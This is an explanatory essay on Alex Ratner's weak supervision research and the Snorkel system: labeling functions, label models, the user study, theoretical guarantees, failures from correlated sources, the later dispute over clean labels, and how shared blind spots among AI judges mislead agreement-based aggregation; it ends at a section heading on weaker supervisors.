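# Alex Ratner's case for weak supervision and what it implies for overseeing AI

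## The argument for programming models with noisy labels, 2016 to 2019

Weak supervision trains machine learning models on labels that are cheap and plentiful but noisy, partial or indirect. Between 2016 and 2019, a group at Stanford University built a general method around it. Alex Ratner was then a graduate student in computer scientist Christopher Ré's research group, as Lorica noted in *Creating large training data sets quickly* (2017). Ratner, Ré and their coauthors proposed that experts write short programs to label examples in bulk, accepting some mistakes, instead of labeling them one by one. They built an open-source system, Snorkel, to test the idea. Ratner later became an assistant professor at the University of Washington and the chief executive of Snorkel AI, a company he co-founded to sell the approach, as he explained in an interview that Determined AI published.

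Ratner and his colleagues based their case on the cost of labels. Other researchers studying how people can oversee AI systems have since taken up the underlying problem of how to train a model without reliably correct answers.

### Labels and what they cost

In supervised learning, someone collects examples and attaches the correct answer, or label, to each, such as "abnormal" for an X-ray or "positive" for a review. A training procedure then adjusts the model until its predictions fit the labels, in the hope that it will also do well on new examples. Correct labels are usually called ground truth. In hand labeling, a person looks at every example. Most of the progress of the 2010s came from deep neural networks, which are models with many layers. Ratner, Bach and colleagues wrote in *Snorkel* (2017), the main paper on the system, that these networks often need tens of thousands to millions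 of labeled examples to reach their best performance.

Labeling examples is affordable when anyone can do it, but much less so when the examples are medical scans and the labeler has to be a radiologist. Labels also go out of date. A company that has sorted its reviews into positive and negative may later want a neutral category, and then somebody has to go through the reviews again.

Weak supervision uses worse labels in order to get many more of them. The labels can come from crowd workers, rules of thumb, an existing classifier that isn't good enough alone, or matching text against a database of known facts ("distant supervision"). In data programming, the method that Ratner, Ré and three coauthors published in 2016, an expert writes each source as a *labeling function*, a short program that labels a data point or abstains, and may be wrong. A *label model* estimates each function's accuracy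 from the pattern of agreements among them and merges their votes into one probabilistic label per example. People then train an *end model*, typically a neural network, on the merged labels and use that model in practice.

### The argument of the 2019 essay

In *Weak Supervision: A New Programming Paradigm for Machine Learning* (2019), Ratner, Varma and colleagues make the case to a general technical audience. They start by claiming that good models had become almost a commodity. Developers could download state-of-the-art models and free software for training them, such as TensorFlow and PyTorch, but not labeled data for their own task.

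*Software 2.0 and Data Programming* (Fu and Orr, 2020), a look back from Ré's lab, describes this view as a bet the lab made four years earlier, when most of the field was building better models. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy came to a similar view in *Software 2.0* (2017). He wrote that in software built on neural networks, architectures and training systems were becoming standard parts, and most of the active development consisted of curating and cleaning labeled datasets.

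Labels are scarce, but they are also where an expert can still influence the model. In the workshop talk *Snorkel + Data Programming*, Ratner (2018) called training data both the bottleneck and "the practical injection point for domain knowledge". The 2019 essay, which the Stanford AI Lab hosted, supports this with a short history. The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s combined hand-written facts and rules with an engine that applied them. They were easy to control, since changing a rule changed the behavior, but they were brittle. The machine learning models of the 1990s learned from labeled data, and experts could influence them in two ways. The models were simple enough to need fairly few labels, and people designed their features, the measurable properties of the data that a model uses. Feature design was mostly a job for machine learning specialists, some of whom spent a whole PhD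 on the features for one task. Deep networks learn their own features, which removed the second way, and they need so many labels that the first became expensive. An ordinary developer could now do little except label a huge training set or adjust the network's architecture. Ratner and his coauthors call deep models "flexible but hard to control".

They propose keeping the rules but using them to label training data, as Snorkel does, instead of to produce answers. An expert system gives a wrong answer or none when it meets a sentence that the rule's author did not foresee. In Snorkel, a rule only has to be informative on average, and the end model can learn other features that tend to occur alongside the rule and use them where no rule applies. Whether end models do this, and how much, is an empirical question that the essay mostly leaves to the group's papers.

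Other researchers were attacking the same bottleneck, and the Stanford AI Lab essay compares weak supervision with three of their approaches, using mammograms as the running case:

- *Active learning* spends the expert's time more carefully. The radiologist labels only the mammograms that would teach the model most, for example those near its current boundary between "tumor" and "no tumor".
- *Semi-supervised learning* combines a small labeled set with a large unlabeled one and relies on general assumptions, such as that similar images probably have the same label. It asks nothing further of the radiologist.
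- *Transfer learning* starts from a model that someone has trained on other data, perhaps tumors in another part of the body, and adapts it.

All three approaches reduce the number of labels that experts must supply, but the authors think some labeling is unavoidable, so they ask whether experts could supply something other than labels. A radiologist, for example, might spend an afternoon writing heuristics that could replace thousands of labels. A team can also combine this with the other approaches. In the Snorkel experiments, the X-ray classifier started from a network pre-trained on ordinary photographs, which is transfer learning.

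The 2019 essay had a predecessor, "Weak Supervision: The New Programming Paradigm for Machine Learning", which Ratner lists on his web page under 12 July 2017. The later title has "A" instead of "The". Ratner wrote the 2017 version with Stephen Bach, Paroma Varma and Ré; by 2019 Braden Hancock and other lab members had joined as authors and Bach was no longer listed. Stanford DAWN's *Snorkel and The Dawn of Weakly Supervised Machine Learning*, a short essay of May 2017, shows most clearly how far the group's case moved in those two years. It already describes labeled data as the bottleneck, calling it "the new new oil", and includes the idea of supervising at a higher level than case by case. But it puts the word "program" in quotation marks, describes a tool mainly for extracting facts from text, and has no results from users, since the workshop that produced them took place that July. The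 2019 additions include those results, the history of expert systems with its worry about control, and a plan for training on many tasks at once.

### What a labeling function looks like

The Snorkel papers use a running example from medicine. The task is to read scientific abstracts and decide, for each chemical and disease that appear in the same sentence, whether the sentence claims that the chemical causes the disease. One labeling function looks for the word "causes" between the two names. In simplified form:

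```
def causes_rule(sentence, chemical, disease):
    if "causes" not in words_between(sentence, chemical, disease):
        return ABSTAIN
    return chemical.position < disease.position
```

The function returns True if the chemical comes first. It returns False if the disease comes first, because the sentence then describes the disease as the cause. It abstains on any sentence without the word, which will be most of them. In the papers' notation, a labeling function is a map λ: X → Y ∪ {∅}, where X is the set of data points, Y the set of possible labels and ∅ an abstention. Running *n* functions over *m* data points gives a table of *m* rows and *n* columns, with many gaps and contradictions. The label model uses only that table.

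Such rules go wrong in predictable ways. *Snorkel*, a set of conference slides (Ratner, 2018), includes a function that marks a chest X-ray report as abnormal when it finds the terms "focal consolidation" and "pneumothorax". The function is right when the report lists them as findings, but it gives the same label to a report that reads "No focal consolidation or pneumothorax". A developer could patch the rule to look for "no", or leave it unchanged and rely on other functions to outvote it.

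This resembles programming because the rules can be patched. A labeling function records the reason for a label, so its author can find the line that produced a bad label, fix it, and rerun the code to relabel the whole dataset. The function can also be reused in the next project. Hand labels record only the decisions, which someone has to make again when the reason changes. With labeling functions, the company that wanted a neutral category for its reviews would edit some rules. Code can also generate labeling functions. Ratner and colleagues show a single statement that turns a public database of chemicals and diseases into two of them, one that returns True for pairs the database lists under "Causes" and one that returns False for pairs under "Treats".

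The comparison is limited, though, because an ordinary program does what its code specifies, while a labeling function influences the end model only through the training labels. The label model weighs each function against the others to produce those labels, and the end model may learn something different from what the function's author meant.

### Many tasks, one model

In *The Role of Massively Multi-Task and Weak Supervision in Software 2.0*, a paper for a database conference in January 2019, Ratner, Hancock and Ré (2018) extended the idea from one model to a whole organization. They borrowed the term "Software 2.0" from Karpathy. According to Fu and Orr, the lab came to prefer it to "data programming" after he visited. Ratner, Hancock and Ré treated labels as the main interface to software. They compared individual labels to machine language, hand-coded labeling functions to assembly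 language, and easier-to-use ways of giving the same information to higher-level languages. One prototype, Babble Labble, turned a person's plain-English explanation of a label into labeling functions. They also suggested recording where radiologists' eyes rest while they read a scan and using that as a signal.

The plan centers on one large model that learns tens or hundreds of weakly supervised tasks from across the organization. In the plan's main example, a composite company called "WebCorp" wants to detect fraud. It gets labels from an old system of linguistic rules, some statistical models of its network, heuristics that a quality team compiles every month, and fraud experts who can describe what they look for but cannot program. When one team notices a new kind of mistake in its webpage classifier, it writes extra labeling functions that use the outputs of other teams' tasks. The monthly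 statistics are not available at the moment a transaction happens, so the central model labels data for a smaller model that runs on live traffic.

The prototype, Snorkel MeTaL, implemented only a little of this. It could combine a small number of logically related tasks, such as telling people from organizations and doctors from lawyers. In early tests it scored 4.1 points higher than a version of data programming that treated the tasks separately. That is some evidence for sharing labels among a few closely related tasks, but hardly any for a shared model of a hundred tasks. In the chain of models, a mistake in one team's task can also become a training label in another's, a risk the paper does not discuss at length.

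### The user study

The claim that writing rules beats labeling by hand rests largely on one experiment. In July 2017 the group ran a two-day workshop with the Mobilize Center, a biomedical data center funded by the US National Institutes of Health. They invited 15 researchers from 33 team applications, based on a strong biomedical project and little or no experience with Snorkel. All could program in Python, and 40% had little or no background in machine learning. One declined to write labeling functions, which left 14 scores.

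Participants had to train a model to find married couples in news articles, a task unrelated to biomedicine. The model had to decide whether a sentence that mentioned two people presented them as spouses. Participants had 2.5 hours of the seven-hour first day to write functions. A blog summary of the paper, *Snorkel* (2018), counts the other 4.5 hours as instruction. Ratner, Bach and colleagues (2019) report in *Snorkel*, the extended version of the paper, that participants wrote a median of ten functions each, with a median length of two lines.

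For comparison, the researchers simulated people who skipped the course and spent all seven hours labeling. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, had already labeled the dataset at an average of ten seconds per label. At that speed, a person could produce about 2,500 labels in the time available, so the researchers drew 15 random samples of 2,500 labels and trained a model on each.

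They scored every model by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), 2PR/(P + R), here on a scale from 0 to 100. Precision is the share of the couples a model reports that are real, and recall is the share of the real couples that it finds. A model needs both to be high to score well.

| | Snorkel participants (14) | Simulated hand labeling (15 samples) |
|---|---|---|
| Average F1 | 30.4 | 20.9 |
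| Best | 48.7 | 29.5 |
| Worst | 12.0 | 11.7 |

In the paper, eight of the 14 participants (57%) matched or beat the hand-labeling baseline, though Ratner's 2018 slides give the share as 71%, which would be ten. Scores varied widely, and the lowest scorers tended to have few rules for recognizing pairs who are *not* married. Ratner and colleagues describe this as a common difficulty, since people find it odd to write rules for the absence of something. The authors' own functions scored 54.2 on the same task.

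The essay's two headline numbers come from these figures. "2.8 times faster" is 7 hours divided by 2.5, which leaves out the time spent learning the tool. With that time included, both sides used seven hours. Users would not need the course again for a second project, so the speedup may be fair for experienced users, but the study did not test anyone on a second project. "45.5% better" compares scores of 30.4 and 20.9, a gain of 9.5 points between two low scores. When the researchers drew 55 samples instead of 15, the hand-labeling average rose to 22.5, which reduces the gain to about 35%.

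A larger gap is in who did the labeling. Crowd workers, not the study's participants, labeled the data for the baseline. The Stanford AI Lab essay describes the study as a comparison between teaching experts to use Snorkel and "spending the equivalent time just hand-labeling data", which sounds as though experts did both. The difference probably matters little for spotting married couples, and it may even have helped the baseline, since the crowd dataset used the majority answer of three workers for each example. But the argument for weak supervision is strongest where labels need a specialist, and the study made no comparison on such a task. It doesn't show whether a radiologist would do better to spend a day writing rules about scans or labeling them.

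Participants also had a small hand-labeled development set to check their functions against. In the paper's own experiments on the spouse task, that set held 2,796 examples, more than the 2,500 that each simulated hand-labeler got for training. The phrase "no hand-labeled training data" is therefore accurate only in the sense that these labeled examples were not used for training.

### What the essays mean by control

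Ratner and his coauthors write in the Stanford AI Lab essay that people have long tried to program AI with expert knowledge, but that models have never before combined so much power with so little insight into how they work. By control they mean that a domain expert who wants to change the model's behavior should have a better option than ordering another hundred thousand labels. Labeling functions provide one, because the expert can see which rule produced a bad label and change it.

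The end model is still a black box. Labeling functions do not reveal why it gave a particular answer, and they cannot force it to follow a particular rule. Ratner and his coauthors want the model to go beyond the rules, so some disagreement with the rules is a sign of success. Distinguishing useful disagreements from new mistakes requires ground truth, which in the Snorkel papers comes from a held-out test set labeled by people who did not write the rules.

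None of the three texts (the 2019 essay, the *Dawn* essay and the Software 2.0 paper) discusses overseeing models more capable than the people who supervise them. The experts in these texts can recognize a correct answer. A radiologist could read every scan in the training set, but the obstacle is the cost of the radiologist's time.

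## Combining noisy sources without correct answers, 2016 to 2018

The label model estimates each labeling function's accuracy from how often it agrees with the others, since there are no correct answers to check the functions against. This works because two functions that are better than chance and make their mistakes independently are usually both right when they agree. A function that often agrees with the others is therefore probably accurate.

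In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating observers' error rates without a reference answer, and researchers later applied the idea to crowd workers. *Data Programming* (Ratner, De Sa and colleagues, 2016) adapted it to labeling functions. Data programming uses a few functions that each label a large part of the dataset, whereas crowdsourcing uses many workers who each label a few items.

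### Coverage, accuracy and the likelihood

The 2016 model covers yes-or-no tasks and codes a yes as +1, a no as −1 and an abstention as 0. Each function *i* has two unknown numbers. Its coverage βᵢ is the probability that it votes on an item at all, and its accuracy αᵢ is the probability that a vote it casts is correct. For any item, then, the function

- gives the correct label with probability βᵢαᵢ,
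- gives the wrong label with probability βᵢ(1 − αᵢ),
- abstains with probability 1 − βᵢ.

The simplest version assumes that yes and no are equally common and that, once the true label is fixed, the functions err independently. The probability of a whole row of votes together with a true label *y* is then ½ times the product of one such term per function. Since nobody knows *y*, the model adds up the two possibilities. Fitting means choosing the values of α and β that make the observed votes most probable:

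```
maximize over α, β:   Σ_x log[ P(votes on x, y = +1) + P(votes on x, y = −1) ]
```

Ratner and colleagues solved this with stochastic gradient descent, which improves the estimates in many small steps.

Once the accuracies are estimated, Bayes' rule turns each row of votes into a probability, which in this model amounts to taking a weighted vote. A function with accuracy α has the weight ln(α/(1 − α)), and the log-odds of yes are the total weight of the yes votes minus the total weight of the no votes. A function that is right half the time gets a weight of zero. Abstentions don't affect the result either, because the model assumes that a function is equally likely to abstain whatever the true label is. Real functions can violate that assumption. For example, a function that looks for the word "causes" may abstain when the word is missing, but a sentence without it is probably less likely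 to describe a cause.

The output is a probabilistic label, such as 0.94, and uncertain labels influence the end model's training less than confident ones.

### An example with three voters

A simplified example shows how agreement between sources can reveal their accuracy. Its arithmetic comes from *Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020), a later paper whose method solves for accuracies three sources at a time. The 2016 paper and Snorkel used a different procedure.

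Suppose three independent voters never abstain and have accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Each vote is +1 or −1, so the product of two votes on an item is +1 if the voters agree and −1 if they disagree. For voters with accuracies *a* and *b*, this product averages (2a − 1)(2b − 1) over many items. To see why, first multiply each vote by the true label. The results average 2a − 1 for one voter and 2b − 1 for the other. Because the voters are independent, the average of the product of these results is the product of their averages. The true label cancels from that product because its square is always 1, which leaves the product of the two votes.

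| Pair of voters | How often they agree | Average product |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.8 | 74% | 0.48 |
| 0.9 and 0.7 | 66% | 0.32 |
| 0.8 and 0.7 | 62% | 0.24 |

Anyone with the votes can compute these averages. Multiplying the two averages that involve the best voter and dividing by the third gives 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. The square root, 0.8, equals 2a − 1, where a is the best voter's accuracy, so a = 0.9.

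But a square root can also be negative. Voters with accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would be mostly wrong but would agree just as often, so they would produce the same table. The method cannot distinguish the two cases from the votes alone, so it has to assume that the voters are more accurate than chance. Fu and colleagues assume that their sources are more accurate than chance on average.

Now suppose the best voter votes yes and the other two vote no. This pattern has probability 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.054 if the truth is yes, and 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.056 if it is no. The probability of yes is 0.054/0.110, or 0.49, so the majority's answer is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. If instead the two better voters vote yes and the weakest votes no, the probability of yes is 0.94. A plain majority vote treats both cases alike. Weighting the votes never changes which answer wins in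 this example, but it shows which labels are little better than a coin flip.

### What the 2016 theorem guarantees

Ratner and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, adding unlabeled data reduces error at the same rate as adding labeled data usually does in supervised learning. With a fixed set of functions, this holds for both the error in the functions' estimated accuracies and the gap between the end model and the best model of its kind. Apart from a logarithmic factor, halving either error takes about four times as many unlabeled items. The expert writes the functions once, and after that the project needs only more unlabeled data, which is often nearly free.

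The theorem for independent functions rests on three main conditions:

- *The label model fits.* For some values of α and β, the model describes the real relation between votes and true labels. This includes the assumption of independent errors.
- *The votes are sufficient.* Given the functions' votes, the features that the end model uses say nothing more about the true label.
- *Training works.* The procedure that trains the end model comes close to the best fit to the noisy labels.

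The simple statement of the theorem also assumes accuracies between 80% and 90%, coverage between 30% and 50%, and at least 2,000 labeling functions. A calculation in the appendix reduces the last figure to about 1,900, but the paper's experiments used between 7 and 146. With 2,000 functions, the formula requires roughly 40 million unlabeled items to estimate accuracies to within about 0.01, while the paper's training sets had between 129,000 and about two million. These numbers are sufficient but may be far from necessary, so the method can work with much less. The theorem supports a claim about the rate of improvement, but it does not explain the paper's results. *Training Complex Models with Multi-Task Weak Supervision* (Ratner, Hancock and colleagues, 2018) acknowledged that earlier guarantees were informative only with thousands of sources, and derived bounds for small numbers of them.

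The proof requires the votes to be sufficient because the label model uses only votes. Two items with the same votes get the same probabilistic label, whatever else they contain, and this is harmless only if nothing else in them bears on the true label. Ratner's function for X-ray reports, for example, ignores the word "No", which is strong evidence of the true label among the reports the function marks abnormal. If no other function corrects the mistake, the end model is trained on many reports with "No … pneumothorax" labeled abnormal and can learn the mistake as a pattern, which more unlabeled reports would reinforce.

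Features can also add useful information that the votes lack. *Snorkel* gives the sentence "Myasthenia gravis presenting as weakness after magnesium administration", on which all 33 labeling functions abstained. The end model correctly classified it as a claim that magnesium caused the disease. If the theorem's condition held exactly, and features added nothing to the votes, the end model could only guess from how common true claims are among sentences on which every function abstains. More generally, no end model could then be more accurate than a perfectly fitted label model, though it could still be useful where the functions cannot run. The theorem therefore guarantees that the end model will learn what the votes contain, but the end model can learn more only if this condition fails.

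Fu and colleagues later dropped the assumption that the label model can describe the data exactly. Their bound on the end model's error adds a term for the distance between the true labels and the best labels the label model can produce. Unlike the rest of the bound, this term does not shrink with more data.

### When a majority vote is enough

Estimating accuracies takes time, and sometimes the result is no more accurate than taking a majority vote. *Snorkel* relates the benefit to the average number of votes per item. When most items have one vote or none, there are few conflicts for the weights to resolve. When items have very many votes, and the voters are independent and better than chance on average, the majority is almost always right. Weighting helps most when items have a few votes that conflict.

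The extended version of *Snorkel* gives upper bounds on how much weighting can improve accuracy when items have few votes and when they have many. With few votes, the average gain is at most d²ᾱ(1 − ᾱ), where *d* is the average number of votes per item and ᾱ is the average accuracy. For d = 0.2 and ᾱ = 0.75, that is less than one percentage point. With many votes, the bound falls exponentially as *d* grows. If 30 functions with an average accuracy of 75% vote on every item, the gain is at most about 2.4 points.

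In the Snorkel applications, the label model's measured gain over the majority vote ranged from 0.1 points on a chemistry task, with 1.2 votes per item, to 7.0 points on radiology reports, with 2.3. A task using electronic health records also had 1.2 votes per item but gained 2.8 points, so the number of votes is only a rough guide to the gain. Snorkel therefore uses the split of votes on each item to determine whether to fit the label model. On the chemistry task it selected the majority vote, which made each run 1.8 times faster.

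The measure somewhat favors weighting because it counts a tied majority vote as an error. Weighting therefore gains a point when it breaks a tie correctly and loses nothing when it breaks one incorrectly. The gains would be smaller if the majority vote broke ties at random.

### Five copies of a coin toss

This method relies on the voters making mistakes independently. Suppose an exact copy of the 80% voter replaces the 70% voter in the example. The best voter's average product with each of the other two is now 0.48, and the two copies have an average product of 1 because they always agree. The formula counts that agreement as evidence of accuracy, so it estimates each copy's accuracy at 100% instead of 80%, and the best voter's at 74% instead of 90%.

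*Snorkel* gives a more extreme example with ten labeling functions. Five always vote identically and are right 50% of the time, no better than chance. The other five err independently and are right 99% of the time. A label model that assumes all ten err independently estimates that the first five are 100% accurate and the other five are 50% accurate.

The fitting procedure worked correctly here, because it found the values that make the votes most probable. One can check this by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability of each part of the data, measured in nats, and adding these up under each of the two interpretations. The interpretation with the lower total makes the data more probable. A fair coin toss adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats. A vote from a 99% accurate source adds 0.056 nats on average (its entropy), since it is nearly always the expected vote.

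| Average cost per item, in nats | Copies 50%, others 99% (true) | Copies 100%, others 50% (false) |
|---|---|---|
| The unknown label | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Five copies | 3.47 | 0 |
| Five independent functions | 0.28 | 3.47 |
| Total | 4.44 | 4.16 |

Each interpretation has to treat one group as coin tosses, which lowers its log-likelihood by 3.47 nats per item. Trusting the copies lowers it no further, because they never disagree. Trusting the accurate functions lowers it by another five times 0.056, or 0.28 nats per item, because they occasionally make a mistake. The false interpretation, which trusts the copies, therefore has the higher log-likelihood by that amount.

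The difference grows with every item and reaches 280 nats after 1,000, which makes the false interpretation more likely by a factor of more than 10¹²¹. Adding unlabeled data, which was supposed to replace correct answers, therefore makes the label model assign more probability to the false interpretation. Its labels are right half the time, but it assigns full confidence to all of them. A majority vote that broke ties at random would be right about 74% of the time.

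The case is contrived, and adding a sixth independent function with 99% accuracy would make the true interpretation the more likely of the two. But most labeling functions are much less accurate. If the independent functions were right 80% of the time, it would take 18 of them to outweigh the same five copies.

### Learning which sources depend on each other

Duplicates arise easily in practice. *Learning the Structure of Generative Models without Labeled Data* (Bach, He and colleagues, 2017) describes a collaborator who had paired every function that looked at the words of a sentence with one that looked at their dictionary forms. The two were often identical, and the results were significantly worse for it.

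The remedy is to specify in the label model which functions depend on each other, so that it does not count the same evidence twice. In 2016, users had to supply this information themselves, for example by declaring that two functions were similar or that one corrected another's mistakes. Many found this too hard, partly because the dependencies changed whenever they edited a function. Bach and colleagues therefore estimated the dependencies from the functions' votes. Their method takes one function at a time and predicts its vote from the others' votes, averaging over the unknown true label. A penalty pushes the strength of every possible dependency toward zero, and those that stay above a threshold are added to the label model. For 100 functions and 10,000 items, this takes about 15 seconds, compared with 45 minutes for fitting all pairs at once.

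On three text tasks, the learned dependencies raised F1 by 2.6, 1.3 and 0.6 points. In another test, the researchers added copies of a random function to the chemical-disease task. With more copies, the independent model "grows more confident that the random noise is accurate." The model with learned dependencies identifies the copies as related and keeps them from outvoting the real functions.

Later work found that modeling dependencies was a less reliable remedy. Rühling Cachay, Boecking and Dubrawski (2021), in *Dependency Structure Misspecification in Multi-Source Weak Supervision Models*, wrote 135 word-based functions for film reviews and 85 for short biographies. They used the true labels to find the strongest dependencies, such as a function for "not worth" correcting one for "worth", and added them to the label model step by step. The first few helped the film-review model slightly.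 Modeling more than a handful made the end models worse than ignoring dependencies, by up to eight points of ROC-AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones. Dependencies found by the 2017 method also made results worse. The researchers suspect that their functions were already close to independent, so the extra parameters mostly added error. *Snorkel* reported a milder problem on the chemical-disease task, where a threshold that let in too many correlations led to overfitting. *Inferring Generative Model Structure with Static Analysis* (2017) instead infers dependencies from the functions' code. In its simulations, learning dependencies from votes worked poorly when they involved more than two functions, even with more data.

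Even the best estimator cannot always determine the accuracies from the votes alone. In the ten-function example, the votes form two groups that agree internally and are unrelated to each other. If a label model can represent any dependence within either group, two explanations fit the data equally well: the copies share a source of error and the other functions track the true label, or the reverse. Ratner and colleagues found in 2018 that many dependency structures leave the accuracies without a unique solution, and built a check that warns users about this.

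Ten items with known labels would be enough to settle the matter, because the chance that the copies are right on all ten is about one in a thousand. In *Comparing the Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Data* (2021), Chen, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, including Ré, showed that dependencies missing from the model bias the accuracies it learns from unlabeled data, however much data there is. Accuracies measured on labeled data do not have this bias. In a case study with equal amounts of data, the model's labels scored an F1 of 64.8 when it learned from unlabeled items and 71.8 when it learned from labeled ones. Computing each accuracy from many different triplets and taking the median raised the unlabeled score to 68.1. Rühling Cachay and colleagues also recommend keeping a small labeled set to compare label models.

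### Panels with a shared blind spot

The same mathematics applies, and the same failure would follow, if the sources were human reviewers or AI models that judge other models' outputs instead of short programs. If several overseers share a blind spot, a method that scores them by agreement raises their scores for making the same mistakes and lowers the score of the one who notices the problem.

In *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026), Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan prove a version of this for AI judges. They construct a case in which every judge is better than chance, but the judges sometimes converge on the wrong answer. Weighting that assumes independence then keeps making a constant share of errors no matter how many judges are added, while a rule that accounts for the dependence between judges makes almost none. In a smaller example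 with three judges, the model that assumes independence gives the wrong label a probability of nearly 100%, even when it uses each judge's exact accuracy. The problem also appears with real AI judges. On one dataset in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), Dawid and Skene's method scored 70.7%, while a majority vote scored 72.0%.

Most blind spots cause fewer shared errors than five copies of one coin toss would, so they are harder to find. Suppose five overseers are each right 90% of the time. If their errors were independent, a unanimous verdict would be wrong about once in 59,000 cases. Now suppose one item in a hundred fools all five, and their other mistakes are independent. A unanimous verdict is then wrong about 1.6% of the time, more than 900 times as often as the label model would estimate. Ten correct labels are unlikely to reveal this. A random sample would need about 300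 items to have a 95% chance of including at least one that fools all five, and each item would need a correct label from someone who does not share the blind spot.

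## Models that outperform their supervisors, 2017 to 2026

Weak supervision pays off most when the end model is better than the labels it learned from.

### Training on probabilistic labels

Ordinary training gives each example one label and adjusts the model to lower a loss, a number that grows as the prediction moves away from the label. A probabilistic label leaves two possible answers, so *Snorkel* uses the expected loss, which weights the loss for each answer by its probability:

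```
minimize over θ:   Σ_i [ p_i · loss(h_θ(x_i), yes) + (1 − p_i) · loss(h_θ(x_i), no) ]
```

Here h_θ is the end model with adjustable parameters θ, x_i is an example, and p_i is the label model's probability that the answer is yes. With the usual logarithmic loss, each example pushes the end model's prediction toward p_i in proportion to the gap between them. If the model starts by predicting 0.5 for every example, a label of 0.94 pushes it toward yes with a strength of 0.44, while a label of 0.49 pushes it toward no with a strength of 0.01.

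The end model takes the sentence or image as input, not the votes. To lower the loss over thousands of examples, it has to find features that predict the labels, including some that appear in no rule. This is how a network could correctly classify the sentence about myasthenia gravis and magnesium, although no rule voted on it. Phrases such as "presenting as" probably occur in other sentences that some rule did vote on, but the paper does not identify which words led to the correct classification.

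Training can also remove mistakes if they are random. If the rules mislabel a random fifth of a group of similar sentences, the best prediction for the group is still the correct label. Training does not remove consistent mistakes, such as the one on "No pneumothorax" reports.

### Snorkel's results

Ratner and his coauthors tested the system on six tasks. The scores are F1 unless the table gives another measure.

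| Task | Label model alone | End model, Snorkel labels | End model, hand labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical reactions in papers | 33.8 | 54.1 | – |
| Pain reports in health records | 74.9 | 81.4 | – |
| Chemical-disease relations | 38.5 | 45.3 | 47.3 |
| Spouses in news articles | 57.4 | 54.2 | 54.2 |
| Abnormal chest X-rays (AUC) | – | 72.0 | 76.2 |
| Sentiment of weather tweets (accuracy) | – | 65.6 | 68.8 |

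The end model beat the label model on three of the four tasks that allow the comparison. On chemical-disease relations, it found many more true claims (recall rose from 30.4 to 54.3) but also produced more false alarms (precision fell from 52.3 to 38.8). Part of this difference arose because the researchers counted the label model's abstentions as "no".

The exception is Spouses, where the end model had lower precision and slightly lower recall than the label model, whose rules already found 62% of the couples. Training the end model on hand labels gave the same score of 54.2, so the model itself may have limited the result.

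Much of the improvement came from simply training a network. When the researchers skipped the label model and trained on an unweighted average of the votes, the network scored 42.0 on chemical-disease relations, above the label model's 38.5. Weighting the votes added 3.3 points.

The X-ray result is impressive for a different reason. The rules work on doctors' written reports, so they could not have done the network's job, which is to work from the image alone. The tweet result is much weaker evidence, because the test set had 64 tweets and the gap between weak supervision and hand labels was two tweets.

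Every task still needed correct labels. The chemical-disease relation task had 888 labeled examples for development and 4,620 for testing, compared with 8,272 unlabeled examples for training. The researchers used the development sets to choose training settings, but could have trained on them instead.

### The dispute over clean labels

*Weaker Than You Think* (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) tested that alternative on eight English text datasets from WRENCH, a weak supervision benchmark that Ratner co-authored. It compared five methods of learning from weak labels, all starting from RoBERTa, a language model pretrained on a large body of text.

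Researchers usually pick a method's settings, such as when to stop training, by checking its results against clean (correct) labels. All five methods beat the weak labels they learned from when tuned this way, but the advantage nearly disappeared when Zhu and colleagues used weak labels for the check or picked settings at random.

A few clean labels were enough for the check, but training on them directly usually worked better. COSINE, one of the strongest weak supervision methods, did better when there were fewer than five clean examples per class. With 10 to 20 per class, RoBERTa trained on the clean examples alone matched or beat COSINE on most of the classification tasks. With 50 clean examples per class, or 500 sentences on the two name-finding tasks, training on weak labels first and clean labels afterward improved on clean labels alone by less than 1% on six of the eight datasets.

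Their experiments also suggest why a model can outperform its labels. They took versions of RoBERTa pretrained on between a million and 100 billion words and trained them all on the same weak labels. The versions with little pretraining soon copied the labels' mistakes. The version with the most pretraining at first agreed with the true labels more often than with the weak ones, and picked up the mistakes only as training continued. Pretraining apparently supplied knowledge that the labeling rules lacked, and the clean labels showed when to stop training.

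Pretraining also helps models learn so much from a few clean labels. *Snorkel* used an older kind of text network in 2017, so the criticism applies better to later practice than to the original results. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that weak supervision may do better in languages without a strong pretrained model.

In *Stronger Than You Think* (2025), Zhang, Cai and colleagues reproduced the 2023 findings but attributed them to easy datasets that had few classes and required little expertise. They built harder tasks and measured the crossover point, the number of clean labels at which training on clean labels alone performs as well as methods that also use weak labels.

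| Task | Classes | Crossover point |
|---|---|---|
| Four of six older benchmarks | 2 to 9 | under 200 |
| Banking77 (bank customers' queries) | 77 | over 1,000 |
| Amazon31 (product reviews) | 31 | over 1,000 |
| Claude9 (unfair clauses in terms of service) | 9 | not reached with 200 |
| ChemProt (chemicals and proteins), old rules | 10 | about 800 |
| ChemProt, improved rules | 10 | about 1,600 |

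Rules help most when some classes are rare, as in Claude9, a dataset unrelated to the AI model Claude. More than 90% of its sentences belong to one class, so a random sample of 200 contains, on average, fewer than 20 from the other eight. A law student wrote rules to find unfair clauses directly. In one comparison using 200 clean labels, adding the weak labels from these rules raised F1 from 0.35 to 0.58.

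The two papers' results on Banking77 conflict less than their titles suggest. A thousand labels over 77 classes is about 13 per class, within the range where Zhu and colleagues saw direct training catch up. Amazon31, at 32 per class, is better evidence for the reply, but the people who wrote its labeling rules had studied 250 correctly labeled examples that the clean-only model did not get. The advantage from weak labels can also be small even when the crossover point is high. On ChemProt, weak labels added 12 points of accuracy with 100 clean labels and half a point with 803.

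Zhang and colleagues also tested whether rules can be reused, one of the main advantages claimed in the 2019 essay. They machine-translated Chinese and Japanese voice commands into English, applied existing English rules, and trained models for the original languages. The crossover points were above 1,000 without any new rules. The label model mattered less. Once end models were also trained on the clean labels, they did about as well with a majority vote as with Snorkel's weighting.

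Neither paper measured how many hours experts spend on rules and on labels, so the original question about cost is still open. Both also assume that someone can supply clean labels at some price.

### When the supervisor is the weaker model

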